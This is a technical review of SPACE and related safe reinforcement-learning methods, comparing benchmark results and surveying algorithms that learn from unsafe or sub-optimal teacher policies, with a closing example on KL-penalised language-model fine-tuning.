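The convergence proofs do not guarantee that SPACE improves reward, so the evidence for using a baseline policy has to come from experiments. PCPO is SPACE without the baseline step, so comparing the two is the most direct test of whether the baseline helps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SPACE learned faster than PCPO and had fewer constraint violations. However, a simpler way of using the same baselines did about as well as SPACE or slightly better in four of the seven settings. Independent benchmarks include PCPO but not SPACE, and PCPO does much worse in them than in its developers' own tests.

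### Tasks and limits

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on the gather, circle, grid and bottleneck tasks from the PCPO experiments, plus the racing game. They ran each method with five different random seeds per setting.

| Setting | What adds 1 to the cost | Limit per episode | Updates | Total time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-gather | collecting a red apple | 0.5 | 1,200 | 60 million |
| Ant-gather | collecting a red apple | 0.2 | 1,500 | 150 million |
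| Point-circle | a step outside the safe region | 5 | 1,000 | 50 million |
| Ant-circle | a step outside the safe region | 5 | 2,500 | 250 million |
| Grid | a step with a light red for over 7 seconds | 0 | 200 | 2 million |
| Bottleneck | a step with a human driver slow for over 10 seconds | 0 | 300 | 7.5 million |
| Racing | using the brake | 5 | 600 | 6 million |

In the gather tasks, each green apple is worth 10 points. The point agent has two green apples and eight red ones, so a careless route easily exceeds the limit of half a red apple per episode. The ant has eight of each and loses 10 points if it falls over. In the traffic tasks, the cost counts every light or driver separately, so it can rise by more than 1 in a single step.

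### The rival methods

PCPO was the only rival that did not use the baseline policy. The others combined it with reinforcement learning in simpler ways:

- **f-CPO** adds a term for divergence from the baseline to CPO's objective, with a fixed weight.
- **f-PCPO** adds the same term to PCPO's reward step, then projects onto the cost limit as usual.
- **d-CPO** and **d-PCPO** are versions of these two methods in which the weight is supposed to fade during training.
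- **Pre-training** first trains the agent to imitate the baseline. Once the agent earns about as much reward as the baseline, training switches to maximising reward.

The printed formulas for these rival methods contain two apparent errors. The first is a wrong sign. In print, f-CPO and f-PCPO maximise $(g+\lambda a)^{\top}\Delta\theta$, where $a$ is the gradient of divergence from the baseline, so a positive weight $\lambda$ rewards moving away from the baseline. The formula should have $g-\lambda a$. In the earlier worked example, where $g=(2,4)$ and $a=(0,-4)$, the printed objective has gradient $(2,0)$ at $\lambda=1$, which cancels the move towards the baseline that reward alone would have produced. The corrected gradient is $(2,8)$.

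The sign error is probably only in the text. Yang and colleagues observed that the divergence of f-CPO and f-PCPO from the human baseline fell throughout training in the racing game, as it should with the correct sign. Anyone reusing these comparison methods should still check the sign in the code.

The second problem is that the printed rule doesn't make the weight fade. The rule is $\lambda_{k+1}=(\lambda_k)^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which moves any positive weight towards 1. With $\beta=0.5$, a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.5, then 0.71, then 0.84. Yang and colleagues also state that they set the weight to 1 in all experiments, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. d-CPO would then be identical to f-CPO, but the two methods gave different results, so the code must differ from the text. A rule such as $\lambda_{k+1}=\beta\lambda_k$ would make the weight fade.

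The weight also affects how fair the comparison is. Yang and colleagues chose hyperparameters by grid search but kept this weight at 1, even though the right value depends on the units of reward and the quality of the baseline. A weight of 1 may have been far too high for the racing game, where the baseline is very poor.

Pre-training had a different disadvantage. As Yang and colleagues describe it, neither of its stages includes the cost limit. A fairer version would imitate the baseline first and then continue training with PCPO.

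### Where SPACE did better

Yang and colleagues report that SPACE earned 40% more reward than the competing methods on average, with 10 times fewer cost violations. They highlight the two traffic tasks and the racing game, where SPACE met the cost limit at least twice as fast and was the only method to meet it in all three. It outperformed the best competing method by at least 10% in the bottleneck and racing tasks.

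In the racing game, SPACE learned from a human baseline that earned a reward of about 5. By the time it reached a reward of 40, SPACE had a third as many violations as PCPO, the best competing method. The fixed-weight methods failed to improve the reward because they kept following the poor baseline. When the weight faded, d-CPO still did not improve its reward, but d-PCPO did better.

The racing game also gives the fairest comparison with PCPO, because its baseline needed only 20 minutes of human play and some training on the recording. In the other tasks, Yang and colleagues trained the baselines with a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. That training used data and probably caused violations, but the comparison does not count them. This is reasonable if the baseline already exists for another purpose, but if someone has to train it specially, the violations from that training should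 count against SPACE.

For the racing task, Yang and colleagues plot reward against cumulative cost, which includes the five brakes that the limit allows in every race. Suppose one learner averages five brakes per race for 100 updates, another averages ten for 40 updates, and both then reach the same reward. Summing these averages gives 500 for the first and 400 for the second, although only the second broke the limit. A threefold difference in cumulative cost therefore does not necessarily mean a threefold difference in violations. In the traffic tasks, the limit is zero, so the two measures are the same.

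The rewards of 5 and 40 are discounted, with $\gamma=0.99$. About 63% of the total weight falls on the first 100 steps of a race that can last 1,000, so these figures mostly describe how well the car starts. The undiscounted reward would better show whether the car can drive the whole track.

### Where the advantage disappeared

In the grid task, SPACE ended with less reward than the other methods. Yang and colleagues explain that SPACE found a policy within the cost limit and the others did not. That is a good reason not to count the lower reward against SPACE, since a traffic controller can easily move more cars if it is allowed to keep some drivers waiting at a red light. SPACE's use of the 2-norm projection in this task, which gave less reward than the KL projection, may also have contributed.

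The results for the point and ant agents are harder to explain away, because Yang and colleagues report in an appendix that d-CPO and d-PCPO did about as well as SPACE or slightly better on reward and cost in these tasks. An imitation term with a changing weight was therefore enough in four of the seven settings. The main text shows the full comparison only for the two traffic tasks and the racing game, which they chose because they were more challenging. SPACE's advantage over these simpler methods depends on those three settings.

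Pre-training gave mixed results. In point-circle and both ant tasks, it satisfied the cost limit but rarely improved the reward. In point-gather, it stopped improving once it matched the baseline, while SPACE kept improving. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the low entropy of the imitating policy. But in the racing game, pre-training reached the same final reward as SPACE, though more slowly and with more violations. Even a very poor baseline did not prevent the agent from later learning to drive well. Because pre-training had no cost limit, the extra violations are unsurprising and are weak evidence of how PCPO would perform from the same starting point.

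Reporting the better of the two projections for each task also slightly inflates the scores. If both projections were equally good, picking the higher of two five-run averages would raise the expected score by about a quarter of the standard deviation between runs. That increase is small compared with a 40% lead, but it could account for part of a 10% lead.

### PCPO in independent benchmarks

SPACE uses the same cost projection as PCPO, so PCPO's results elsewhere are relevant to both. Much of the independent evidence comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In its velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running but must keep its speed down. In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

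*On-Policy Algorithms*, from the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives results for 14 of these tasks after 10 million time steps, with a cost limit of 25. *OmniSafe* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, contains matching scores for several other algorithms. PCPO earned less reward than CPO in 13 of the 14 tasks. Both methods met the limit in all six velocity tasks. PCPO exceeded the limit in seven of the eight navigation tasks, and CPO exceeded it in all eight.

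The projection can do badly, as it did on the harder of the two point-robot goal tasks. Unconstrained TRPO earned a reward of 25.6 there, with a cost of 202. PCPO earned a reward of only 1.1, yet its cost was 51.9, twice the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable cost penalty, did better than PCPO on both measures, with a reward of 4.6 and a cost of 26.0.

Based on all the training episodes in four tasks, OmniSafe's *Case Study* describes PCPO as more conservative than CPO, with lower costs and rewards. The final results support the claim about rewards, but PCPO had the lower final cost in only six of the 14 tasks. The case study also removes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This makes the charts easier to read but can remove the worst violations, which matter most in a safety test.

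Three other comparisons include PCPO. When testing CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues ran PCPO in OmniSafe with the same limit of 25. Wagner and colleagues used the SafePO library with a limit of zero. *GUARD* (2023), a separate benchmark, includes tasks where different robots must reach a goal among eight hazards called ghosts. The table shows some of the results as reward, then cost.

| Source | Task | PCPO | CPO |
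|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | Ant velocity | 2,257 / 10.4 | 3,099 / 14.1 |
| OmniSafe | Hopper velocity | 1,551 / 15.5 | 1,714 / 13.4 |
| OmniSafe | Humanoid velocity | 5,852 / 0.2 | 6,465 / 0.2 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Ant velocity | 1,729 / 18.5 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Hopper velocity | 1,113 / 22.5 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Humanoid velocity | 4,706 / 14.7 | 6,213 / 18.3 |
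| Wagner and colleagues | Car circle | 12 / 4.4 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Wagner and colleagues | Point goal | −1.6 / 18 | −1.5 / 9.3 |
| Wagner and colleagues | Swimmer velocity | −8.2 / 73 | −3.8 / 0.02 |
| *GUARD* | Point robot | 26.0 / 3.9 | 26.5 / 2.6 |
| *GUARD* | Walker | 43.9 / 9.3 | 60.1 / 9.2 |
| *GUARD* | Robot arm | 126.4 / 10.2 | 114.9 / 15.2 |

With a cost limit of zero, PCPO had a higher cost than CPO in all seven of Wagner and colleagues' tasks, and its reward was negative in five. Its best result was in car circle, where it earned far more reward than CPO at a somewhat higher cost. This task resembles the circle tasks in PCPO's original experiments, so those experiments may have included a type of problem that suits the method. The robot arm in *GUARD* is another exception, where PCPO beat CPO on both reward and cost.

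These results agree with the comparison by CUP's developers, in which PCPO exceeded four of five limits. PCPO can beat CPO on particular tasks, but its large advantage in the original experiments does not appear in most others.

### Why the benchmarks may understate PCPO

The benchmarks trained PCPO on much less data than its developers did. OmniSafe's runs lasted 10 million steps, whereas the point and ant tasks in the SPACE experiments ran for 50 to 250 million. The benchmarks also used smaller batches, which make the projection less accurate. Wagner and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per update for networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, or roughly two to four steps per parameter, compared with about 20 per parameter in the SPACE point and ant tasks.

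Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, also blame approximation. They argue that CPO and similar methods often fail to stay within their limits in complex tasks, partly because they run too few conjugate-gradient iterations and partly because the reward and cost gradients conflict. Their method replaces conjugate gradients with a layer-by-layer approximation of the Fisher matrix that is easy to invert. The explanation about iterations fits PCPO's trouble in the grid task, where doubling the number of iterations lowered the cost.

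The libraries' implementations of PCPO may also differ from the published method. OmniSafe's guide to PCPO includes a step-length search, taken from CPO, that the original PCPO does not use. This search can shorten an update meant to remove the whole violation. The OmniSafe and Belouadah results were produced with the same code, so they are not fully independent evidence about the algorithm.

PCPO is also easy to confuse with other methods. The OmniSafe benchmark page expands the abbreviation as "Proximal Constrained Policy Optimization", although the library's guide describes the projection method. The PCPO scores in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) belong to a different algorithm. It earned more reward than every method it was compared with in the Hopper, Walker and Ant tasks, but those results are not evidence for projection.

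The weak benchmark results matter for SPACE because it becomes identical to PCPO once the baseline region is large enough. A good baseline could still lead the learner to a better policy before then. It might also reduce the need for large cost corrections, which are the least reliable. But SPACE does not make the cost projection more accurate.

None of these comparisons includes SPACE, and it is unclear whether anyone outside its developers' group has rerun it. One obstacle is that standard benchmarks do not supply baseline policies, so a tester has to create them. Another is that the published code depends on rllab and Theano, which are no longer actively developed. Adding a baseline step to a current implementation of PCPO would probably be easier than getting the original code to run.

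### A fairer comparison

The most important control is SPACE with only the baseline step switched off, keeping the same network, initial policy, trust region, batch size and projection. A tester who starts from a library's implementation of PCPO should first check that the cost gradient and the excess cost are on the same scale, and use the same step-length search, if any, in both versions.

Three more controls help explain any difference:

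| Control | What comparing it with SPACE tests |
|---|---|
| SPACE with the learner's own untrained policy as the baseline | whether the baseline's skill matters, or only staying near some fixed policy |
| Imitating the baseline, then PCPO | whether the baseline is useful beyond providing a starting point |
| PCPO with a fading imitation term | whether projecting onto a region works better than a weighted penalty |

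The first of these is useful because staying near any fixed policy slows learning, which could reduce violations even if the baseline contains no information about the task. The tester should try as many starting weights and fading rates for the imitation term as settings of $h_D$.

**Measuring violations.** The measure should count only cost above the limit, added up over the whole of training:

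$$V_K=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-h_C\big).$$

In the earlier example, the measure is 0 for the driver who always averages five brakes and 200 for the one who averages ten. Noise inflates it slightly, because a policy exactly at the limit will seem to exceed it in about half the batches. If the estimates of average cost have a standard deviation of 0.5, this adds about 0.2 per update, or 120 over 600 updates. All methods should therefore use the same number of episodes per batch. Counting the individual episodes that exceed the limit would also help, since an acceptable average can hide a few very bad ones.

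Belouadah and colleagues propose two other measures, the fraction of training epochs spent over the limit and the number of epochs needed to recover from each violation. They leave the first 30% of training out of the fraction. For SPACE, the fraction should be counted from the first update, because the baseline has the most influence early in training.

**Reward at equal violations.** Comparing only final reward favours methods that break the limit, as in the grid task. It would be better to set several budgets for $V_K$ and record the highest reward each run reaches before exceeding each budget, counting only policies within the limit. The reward and cost of those policies should be checked on new episodes, because picking the highest of many noisy estimates makes a policy look better than it is. If the baseline was trained for the experiment, the violations and time steps from its training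 should count too.

**Choosing the baselines.** Four baselines, covering each combination of high or low reward and cost above or below the limit, would separate the effects of reward and cost. Their actions should be similarly random, because randomness affects how strictly a given $h_D$ binds. The tester should measure each baseline's reward and cost over at least 100 episodes before training begins. At least one baseline should come from a source that Yang and colleagues did not test, such as a hand-written controller.

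With five random seeds per method, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in mean reward only if the difference is at least about two standard deviations. If the standard deviation across seeds is 20% of the mean, that is a 40% difference. Detecting a 10% difference with the same probability would take about 64 seeds per method.

Results for the same algorithm can differ just as much between research groups. In the Ant, Hopper and Humanoid tasks, PCPO earned between 24% and 39% more reward in OmniSafe's results than in Belouadah and colleagues', although both used the same library and cost limit. The two groups averaged their results differently, and other settings may have differed too. The gap is nearly as large as SPACE's average lead over the other algorithms, so researchers should never compare a new SPACE score with a PCPO score from another paper.

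One run of the racing game took almost a week on the original hardware, so most groups could not do 64 runs per method. Point-gather is more practical. Each SPACE update took about 25 seconds there, so a full run took 8.4 hours, and 64 runs would need about 22 days on one machine or two days on eleven. A tester could measure small differences in point-gather and use a few runs of the racing game to check whether a large effect also appears with image inputs. For both tasks, the results should include the worst run as well as the average, with no outliers removed.

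## Other ways to learn from an unsafe or sub-optimal teacher

SPACE suits a user who has a baseline policy, knows its action probabilities and can accept some violations during training. Other methods are often better in other situations. With a reliably safe teacher, an agent can learn with almost no violations, and someone with only recorded data can train a starting policy from it. The methods differ most in what they require of the teacher, and few can use a teacher that is both unsafe and bad at the task.

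### A teacher that is already safe

Suppose the limit is an average of five brakes per race, and a cautious driver averages one. A new, untested driver might brake at all 1,000 steps of a race. If the new driver takes a random 0.4% of the races and the cautious driver takes the rest, the average is still just under five. The agent can try an unknown policy now and then without breaking the limit on expected cost. Data from those races narrows the uncertainty. Once it rules out more than nine brakes per race, the new driver can take half of the races.

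A teacher who averages 20 brakes leaves no such room, and neither does one exactly at the limit, because the room depends on how far the teacher is below the limit. Mixing either teacher with some other policy might be safe, but the agent can't know which policy to mix in until it has tried some.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turn this idea into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from the results. The uncertainty of each estimate shrinks with the square root of the count. OptPess-LP adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the reward, which encourages exploration, and another multiple to the cost, which discourages risk. It then works as follows:

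1. Run the safe policy until its own pessimistic cost estimate falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit.
2. After that, consider only policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

With high probability, no policy that OptPess-LP runs exceeds the limit on expected cost. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the total reward lost compared with always running the best safe policy grows at most as

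$$\frac{H^3}{h_C-J_C(\pi_B)}\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|K},$$

ignoring logarithms and terms that do not grow with $K$. The average loss per episode therefore tends to zero, but the bound is larger when the safe policy has less margin.

Liu and colleagues also consider a user who knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its $J_C$, but does not have the policy itself. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the total violation is computed by adding up $J_C-h_C$ over all episodes before discarding negative totals, so an episode four brakes under the limit can cancel one that is four over.

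Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (*DOPE*, 2021) found that OptPess-LP is so pessimistic about cost that it keeps running the safe policy for a very long time. Their algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. This lowers the bound on lost reward by a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$.

The DOPE paper tests its algorithm on a simulated media player that chooses between a fast and a slow connection. The player may use the fast connection an average of five times per ten-step episode, and the safe baseline uses it once. Over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, and DOPE lost much less reward. An algorithm without the pessimistic cost estimate learned faster than either but broke the limit many times.

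DOPE still has to start by repeating the safe policy for on the order of $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^4/(h_C-J_C(\pi_B))^2$ episodes. For the media player, which has 21 states and two actions, this is about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. DOPE also counts visits to each state, and the racing game has far too many possible screen images for that.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to large state spaces in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. The computation no longer depends on the number of states. The algorithm runs the safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's safety is still uncertain. For a simplified one-step version of the problem, the paper proves that the number of these runs grows only logarithmically with the length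 of training.

Neural-network policies need a different approach. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers*, a 2025 survey, describes LB-SGD, which adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective. In its simplest form, the barrier is a small multiple of $\log(h_C-J_C(\theta))$, which falls towards minus infinity as $J_C(\theta)$ approaches the limit $h_C$. If the first policy is safe and the steps are small enough, later policies stay within the limit with high probability. The logarithm is undefined for a policy that starts over the limit. The guarantee also depends on smoothness assumptions that are hard to check for a neural network.

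### A safe guide from a simulator or old data

If no safe policy exists yet, it may be possible to train one in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) does this before the real task is known. Its method, SaGui, trains a guide that receives the safety cost but no task reward. The guide is rewarded for the distance it moves at each step, so it learns to explore widely within the cost limit. It can exceed the limit during training because nothing in the simulator can be harmed.

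A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. In the more successful version of SaGui, the student controls the start of each episode. As soon as it incurs any cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also receives an extra reward of

$$\omega\log\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)}$$

for each action. Averaged over the student's actions, this is a penalty of $\omega$ times its KL divergence from the guide, in the same direction as in SPACE. The weight $\omega$ equals the penalty weight that the learning algorithm puts on cost. It rises while the student is unsafe and falls once the student is safe.

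Yang, Simão and colleagues compared seven methods on three robot navigation tasks, with ten runs each. Only EGPO, which relies on an expert already trained on the real task, and this version of SaGui behaved safely throughout training. Gradually reducing the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule was not safe, and neither was starting CPO from a pre-trained safe policy. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student did not learn a safe, high-reward policy.

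The guide's safety depends on the simulator's accuracy. The proof that the guide stays safe in the real task assumes that the simulator reproduces everything in that task that affects cost, and that the guide trained under a cost limit at least as strict as the real task's. If the limit is zero, handing control to the guide after the first cost is also too late. An unsafe guide could make the student less safe, since the student would be pulled towards it most strongly when over the limit.

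*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Coros and Krause, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a cautious policy, which can come from a small amount of old data or an imperfect simulator. SOOPER learns a probabilistic model of the environment and uses the model's optimistic estimates of reward to guide exploration. It returns control to the cautious policy when a pessimistic estimate of safety requires it. The agent practises inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy takes over. Coros and Krause prove that the agent can reach a near-optimal policy even though the cautious one is sub-optimal. SOOPER is a strong candidate when a user has a conservative controller and the environment is simple enough to model well.

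### A capable teacher that breaks the limit

Many existing controllers do their job well but don't account for a new safety rule. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, observe that in most robot tasks a safe policy differs from the unsafe one in only a few dangerous situations. Their baseline agent maximises reward without regard to safety. A second, safe agent learns to minimise the squared distance between its actions and the baseline's while meeting a safety requirement. The multiplier that enforces this requirement starts at zero, so the safe agent first copies the baseline's skills and then corrects the dangerous behaviour.

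The baseline can learn at the same time, or it can be a fixed policy or a conventional controller. The method compares actions rather than probabilities, so it avoids the infinite KL divergences that a deterministic controller causes in SPACE.

In one test, a four-legged robot had to run along an avenue without leaving it or exceeding 1.5 metres per second. Both agents learned from scratch, with three runs per method:

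| Method | Reward after 1 million steps | Final reward | Final cost | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Correction from Baseline | 898 | 898 | 1.77 | 0.5 million |
| CPO | 550 | 915 | 2.65 | 10 million |
| PPO with a cost multiplier | 571 | 944 | 2.71 | 10 million |

The correction method needed a twentieth of the data the other methods did, but they eventually earned slightly more reward. In a second test, a robot arm had to push a cube to a target without touching an obstacle. With a fixed, pre-trained baseline, the safe agent succeeded about 80% of the time. CPO stayed below 30%, even when it started from a copy of the same baseline.

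The final reward is lower because the safe policy closest to the baseline is not always the best safe policy. Suppose the reward is $-x^2-4y^2$ and the safety rule requires $x+y\ge1$. The best policy without the rule is $(0,0)$, and the nearest safe point to it is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, with a reward of −1.25. The best safe point is $(0.8,\,0.2)$, with a reward of −0.8. The gap could be far larger with a bad baseline. The safe policy nearest to the racing game's human baseline would probably still drive badly, because the safe agent has no reward objective. SPACE takes a reward step in every update, so it can perform much better than a poor teacher.

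Training is also unsafe. Each step uses either the baseline's action or the safe agent's, chosen at random, and in the running task the baseline broke the rules at almost every step. Zhang and colleagues say they aim to learn "safety", not to learn "safely". The method is therefore suitable only for simulators and other settings where violations during training do no harm.

*PACT* (2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion policies, which generate a robot's actions by gradually removing noise. It searches for the safe policy with the smallest KL divergence from a pre-trained one, using multipliers to enforce the safety constraints. It doesn't need the original policy's training data, which users of a downloaded model often can't obtain. Because the objective contains no task reward, this method too depends on a capable starting policy.

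### A teacher who can take over

A human supervisor or an expert controller can prevent some accidents by taking control during training. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) introduced EGPO, in which an expert takes over whenever the student's behaviour differs too much from what the expert would do. The safety cost during training was almost zero, lower than when the expert drove alone. The trained student completed 85% of the test drives. In Yang, Simão and colleagues' navigation tasks, however, EGPO's training was safe, but the student was not safe without the expert.

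Letting an imperfect teacher take over whenever it disagrees with the student works badly. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cautious teacher who always stays behind a slow car. The teacher takes the wheel each time the student tries to overtake, so the student never learns to overtake.

Their method, TS2C, compares expected results instead of actions. The teacher takes over only if

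$$V^{\pi_B}(s)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_B}(s,a)\big]>\varepsilon,$$

where $V^{\pi_B}$ and $Q^{\pi_B}$ are estimates of future reward if the teacher drives from now on, or after the student's next action. An overtaking move with a good expected result is allowed. The teacher also takes over when several separately trained estimates of $Q^{\pi_B}$ disagree, which suggests that the car is in unfamiliar territory. The student loses some reward just before each takeover, so it learns to need fewer of them.

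To include safety, TS2C subtracts $\eta$ times the cost from the reward. If $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the combined behaviour of teacher and student, its cost during training satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{mix}})\le J_C(\pi_B)+\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)}+\frac{J_R(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J_R(\pi_B)}{\eta}.$$

Here $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how often the teacher intervenes, with more weight on states where the two policies differ. A large $\eta$ makes the last two terms small, but the teacher's cost remains. For a teacher who brakes 20 times per race, the bound is then about 20, which is too high to guarantee a limit of five. The paper's abstract describes the safety guarantee as unaffected by the teacher's performance, which is true if performance means skill at the task but not if it includes safety.

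Xue and colleagues trained the student on 100 simulated road scenes and tested it on 50 others, with four runs per method. TS2C's student converged within 200,000 steps and performed well with strong, medium and weak teachers. EGPO's student did much worse with the medium and weak teachers. TS2C also had a lower training cost than EGPO.

Some teachers are reliable only in certain situations. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (2024) gives the guide a confidence score between 0 and 1 in each state and compares four ways of using such a guide. Only one, Parameterized Action Guided, both keeps the agent safe and overcomes a bad guide. Always following the guide where its confidence score is high keeps the agent safe but can't correct a bad guide, while two softer methods can overcome a bad guide but don't keep the agent safe. The user has to supply the confidence score,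 which may be hard when the guide is a human driver.

Human takeovers are also often imperfect. A supervisor may rightly see that a robot is about to fail but correct it clumsily. RLIF, as described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), gives the agent a negative reward when a person steps in, so the agent relies only on the person's judgement that something was going wrong, not on the quality of the correction. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do, and keeps the human as a last resort. *ROVE* (2026) also treats human interventions as mixed in quality, because humanoid robots are hard to control remotely.

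These methods suit a user who can watch all of training. SPACE requires less of a human teacher, who can leave after recording some demonstrations.

### Recorded data and no teacher to consult

Sometimes only old logs of a teacher's behavior are available. Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy from these logs without interacting with the environment, and online training can then improve the policy. The logs must include costs, but researchers can sometimes add them later. In the racing game, for example, they could compute the cost by counting how often the driver brakes in the recorded actions.

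Continuing from the offline policy with an ordinary safe learning algorithm often fails. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, identify two reasons:

- **Wrong cost estimates.** Offline training deliberately exaggerates the cost of actions that are missing from the data. Most recorded actions cost nothing, so the agent expects almost no cost if it repeats them and a high cost if it does anything else. It then avoids exploring, even when it is far below the limit.
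- **A wrong penalty weight.** Online training needs a suitable initial weight on cost, and the offline weight can be useless for this. In one task, the offline algorithm ended with a weight of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65.

Their method, Marvel, first keeps the offline policy fixed and re-evaluates it on the recorded data without the exaggerated costs. In the task with the mismatched weights, the rank correlation between estimated and actual rewards on recorded situations rose from −0.39 to 0.83. During online training, Marvel adjusts the penalty weight with a controller that responds to the size, persistence and growth of the violation.

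The table shows reward, then cost, after the first fifth of online training, averaged over five runs. The cost limit is 20.

| Task | Offline policy | Direct fine-tuning | Training from scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 55 / 0 | 171 / 89 | 580 / 19 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 384 / 64 | 337 / 74 | 538 / 17 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39 | 1.1 / 0 | 1.2 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 1,696 / 181 | 39 / 0 | 1,344 / 19 |

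Marvel can start from an offline policy that is either unsafe or low in reward. In CarRun, the offline policy earned a high reward but far exceeded the safety limit, and Marvel removed the violation within 300 episodes while keeping nearly all the reward. In BallCircle, the offline policy was safe but earned little reward, which Marvel more than tripled. The comparison with rival methods is fairly strict because Chen and colleagues gave them the same controller for the penalty weight.

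However, Marvel is not safe from the first episode, because the re-evaluated estimates encourage exploration, which can raise cost sharply at the start. When a different offline algorithm supplied the CarRun policy, cost was still 60 after 300 episodes, though it ended at 19. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that offline-to-online learning "is not a loophole around safety". Once the policy collects new data, it must meet the same safety requirements as any other online system.

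*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) adds protection while fine-tuning a robot's offline policy. Before the robot takes an action, the method predicts the action's future cost. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy chooses the action instead. This should reduce early failures as long as the cost predictions are accurate and the recovery policy can get the robot out of trouble.

### Filtering single actions

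The recovery policy in *Failure-Aware RL* is one kind of safety filter. A filter checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that looks unsafe. PCPO and SPACE instead correct the whole policy once per batch of data, using average costs. A filter can stop a dangerous action the first time the agent proposes it, but only if the filter can recognise the danger from the current state.

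A limit on a total is hard for a filter to enforce, because no single brake is unsafe in itself. One solution is to include the number of remaining brakes in the state. The filter can then block a sixth brake, which guarantees at most five in every race, not just on average. But if the sixth brake was the only way to stay on the track, blocking it sends the car off the track, so the policy has to learn to save its brakes for where they are needed.

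Lyapunov-based methods offer a less abrupt way to turn a limit on total cost into a rule for each state. They assign every state a non-negative budget $L(s)$, with $L(s_0)\le h_C$ at the start, and require that

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[C(s,a)+L(s')\big]\le L(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The expected cost of the current step plus the budget left afterwards must fit within the current budget. Summed over an episode, the budgets cancel in neighbouring pairs, so the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$. The usual way to construct $L$ is to take a safe baseline's expected remaining cost in each state and share out the unused part of the limit. A baseline that averages 20 brakes would give a starting budget of 20, so this construction also needs a safe teacher.

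*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter need not make the agent worse at its task, even though it rules out some actions. If the filter blocks every unsafe action and interferes no more than necessary, learning with it eventually reaches the same performance as solving the safety-constrained problem directly. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, agents with a valid filter had no violations and matched or exceeded the performance of the baselines.

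Such a filter is hard to build. Zhang and colleagues added a common kind to their pre-trained robot arm. It predicts the risk of each action with a linear approximation, then makes the smallest change to the action that brings the predicted risk within the limit. With the filter, the arm succeeded only about half the time, compared with 80% for their corrected policy. They attribute the gap to the approximation and to the filter evaluating only the next action rather than the whole route.

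Other filters learn from experience. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one alongside the policy. The filter estimates a barrier function, which bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and replaces actions that would make this probability too high. The guarantee improves with more exploration, so it is weakest early in training.

A filter usually has to stay in place after training, since the policy may depend on it. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, build the correction into the network instead. Their training alternates one ordinary imitation step with several safety steps, which move the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. On a simulated racing task, this reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% without increasing lap times. Adding a penalty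 for violations to the imitation objective left about six times as many episodes with a violation, even with the best penalty weight. The method takes more computation to train and needs a known set of safe actions to project onto, and its guarantee covers only the training states. It also learns only by imitation, so it needs a fast teacher.

### Unsafe reference models in language-model training

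Developers often fine-tune a language model with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a reference model, usually the version from before fine-tuning. If the purpose is to make the model safer, the reference is an unsafe baseline. Suppose it gives a harmful answer to half of a set of dangerous requests, and each harmful answer loses one point of reward. With a KL weight of 0.5, the policy that maximises the combined objective still gives harmful answers 12% of the time. A weight of 0.1 reduces this to about 0.005%, but it also does less to preserve the model's other abilities.

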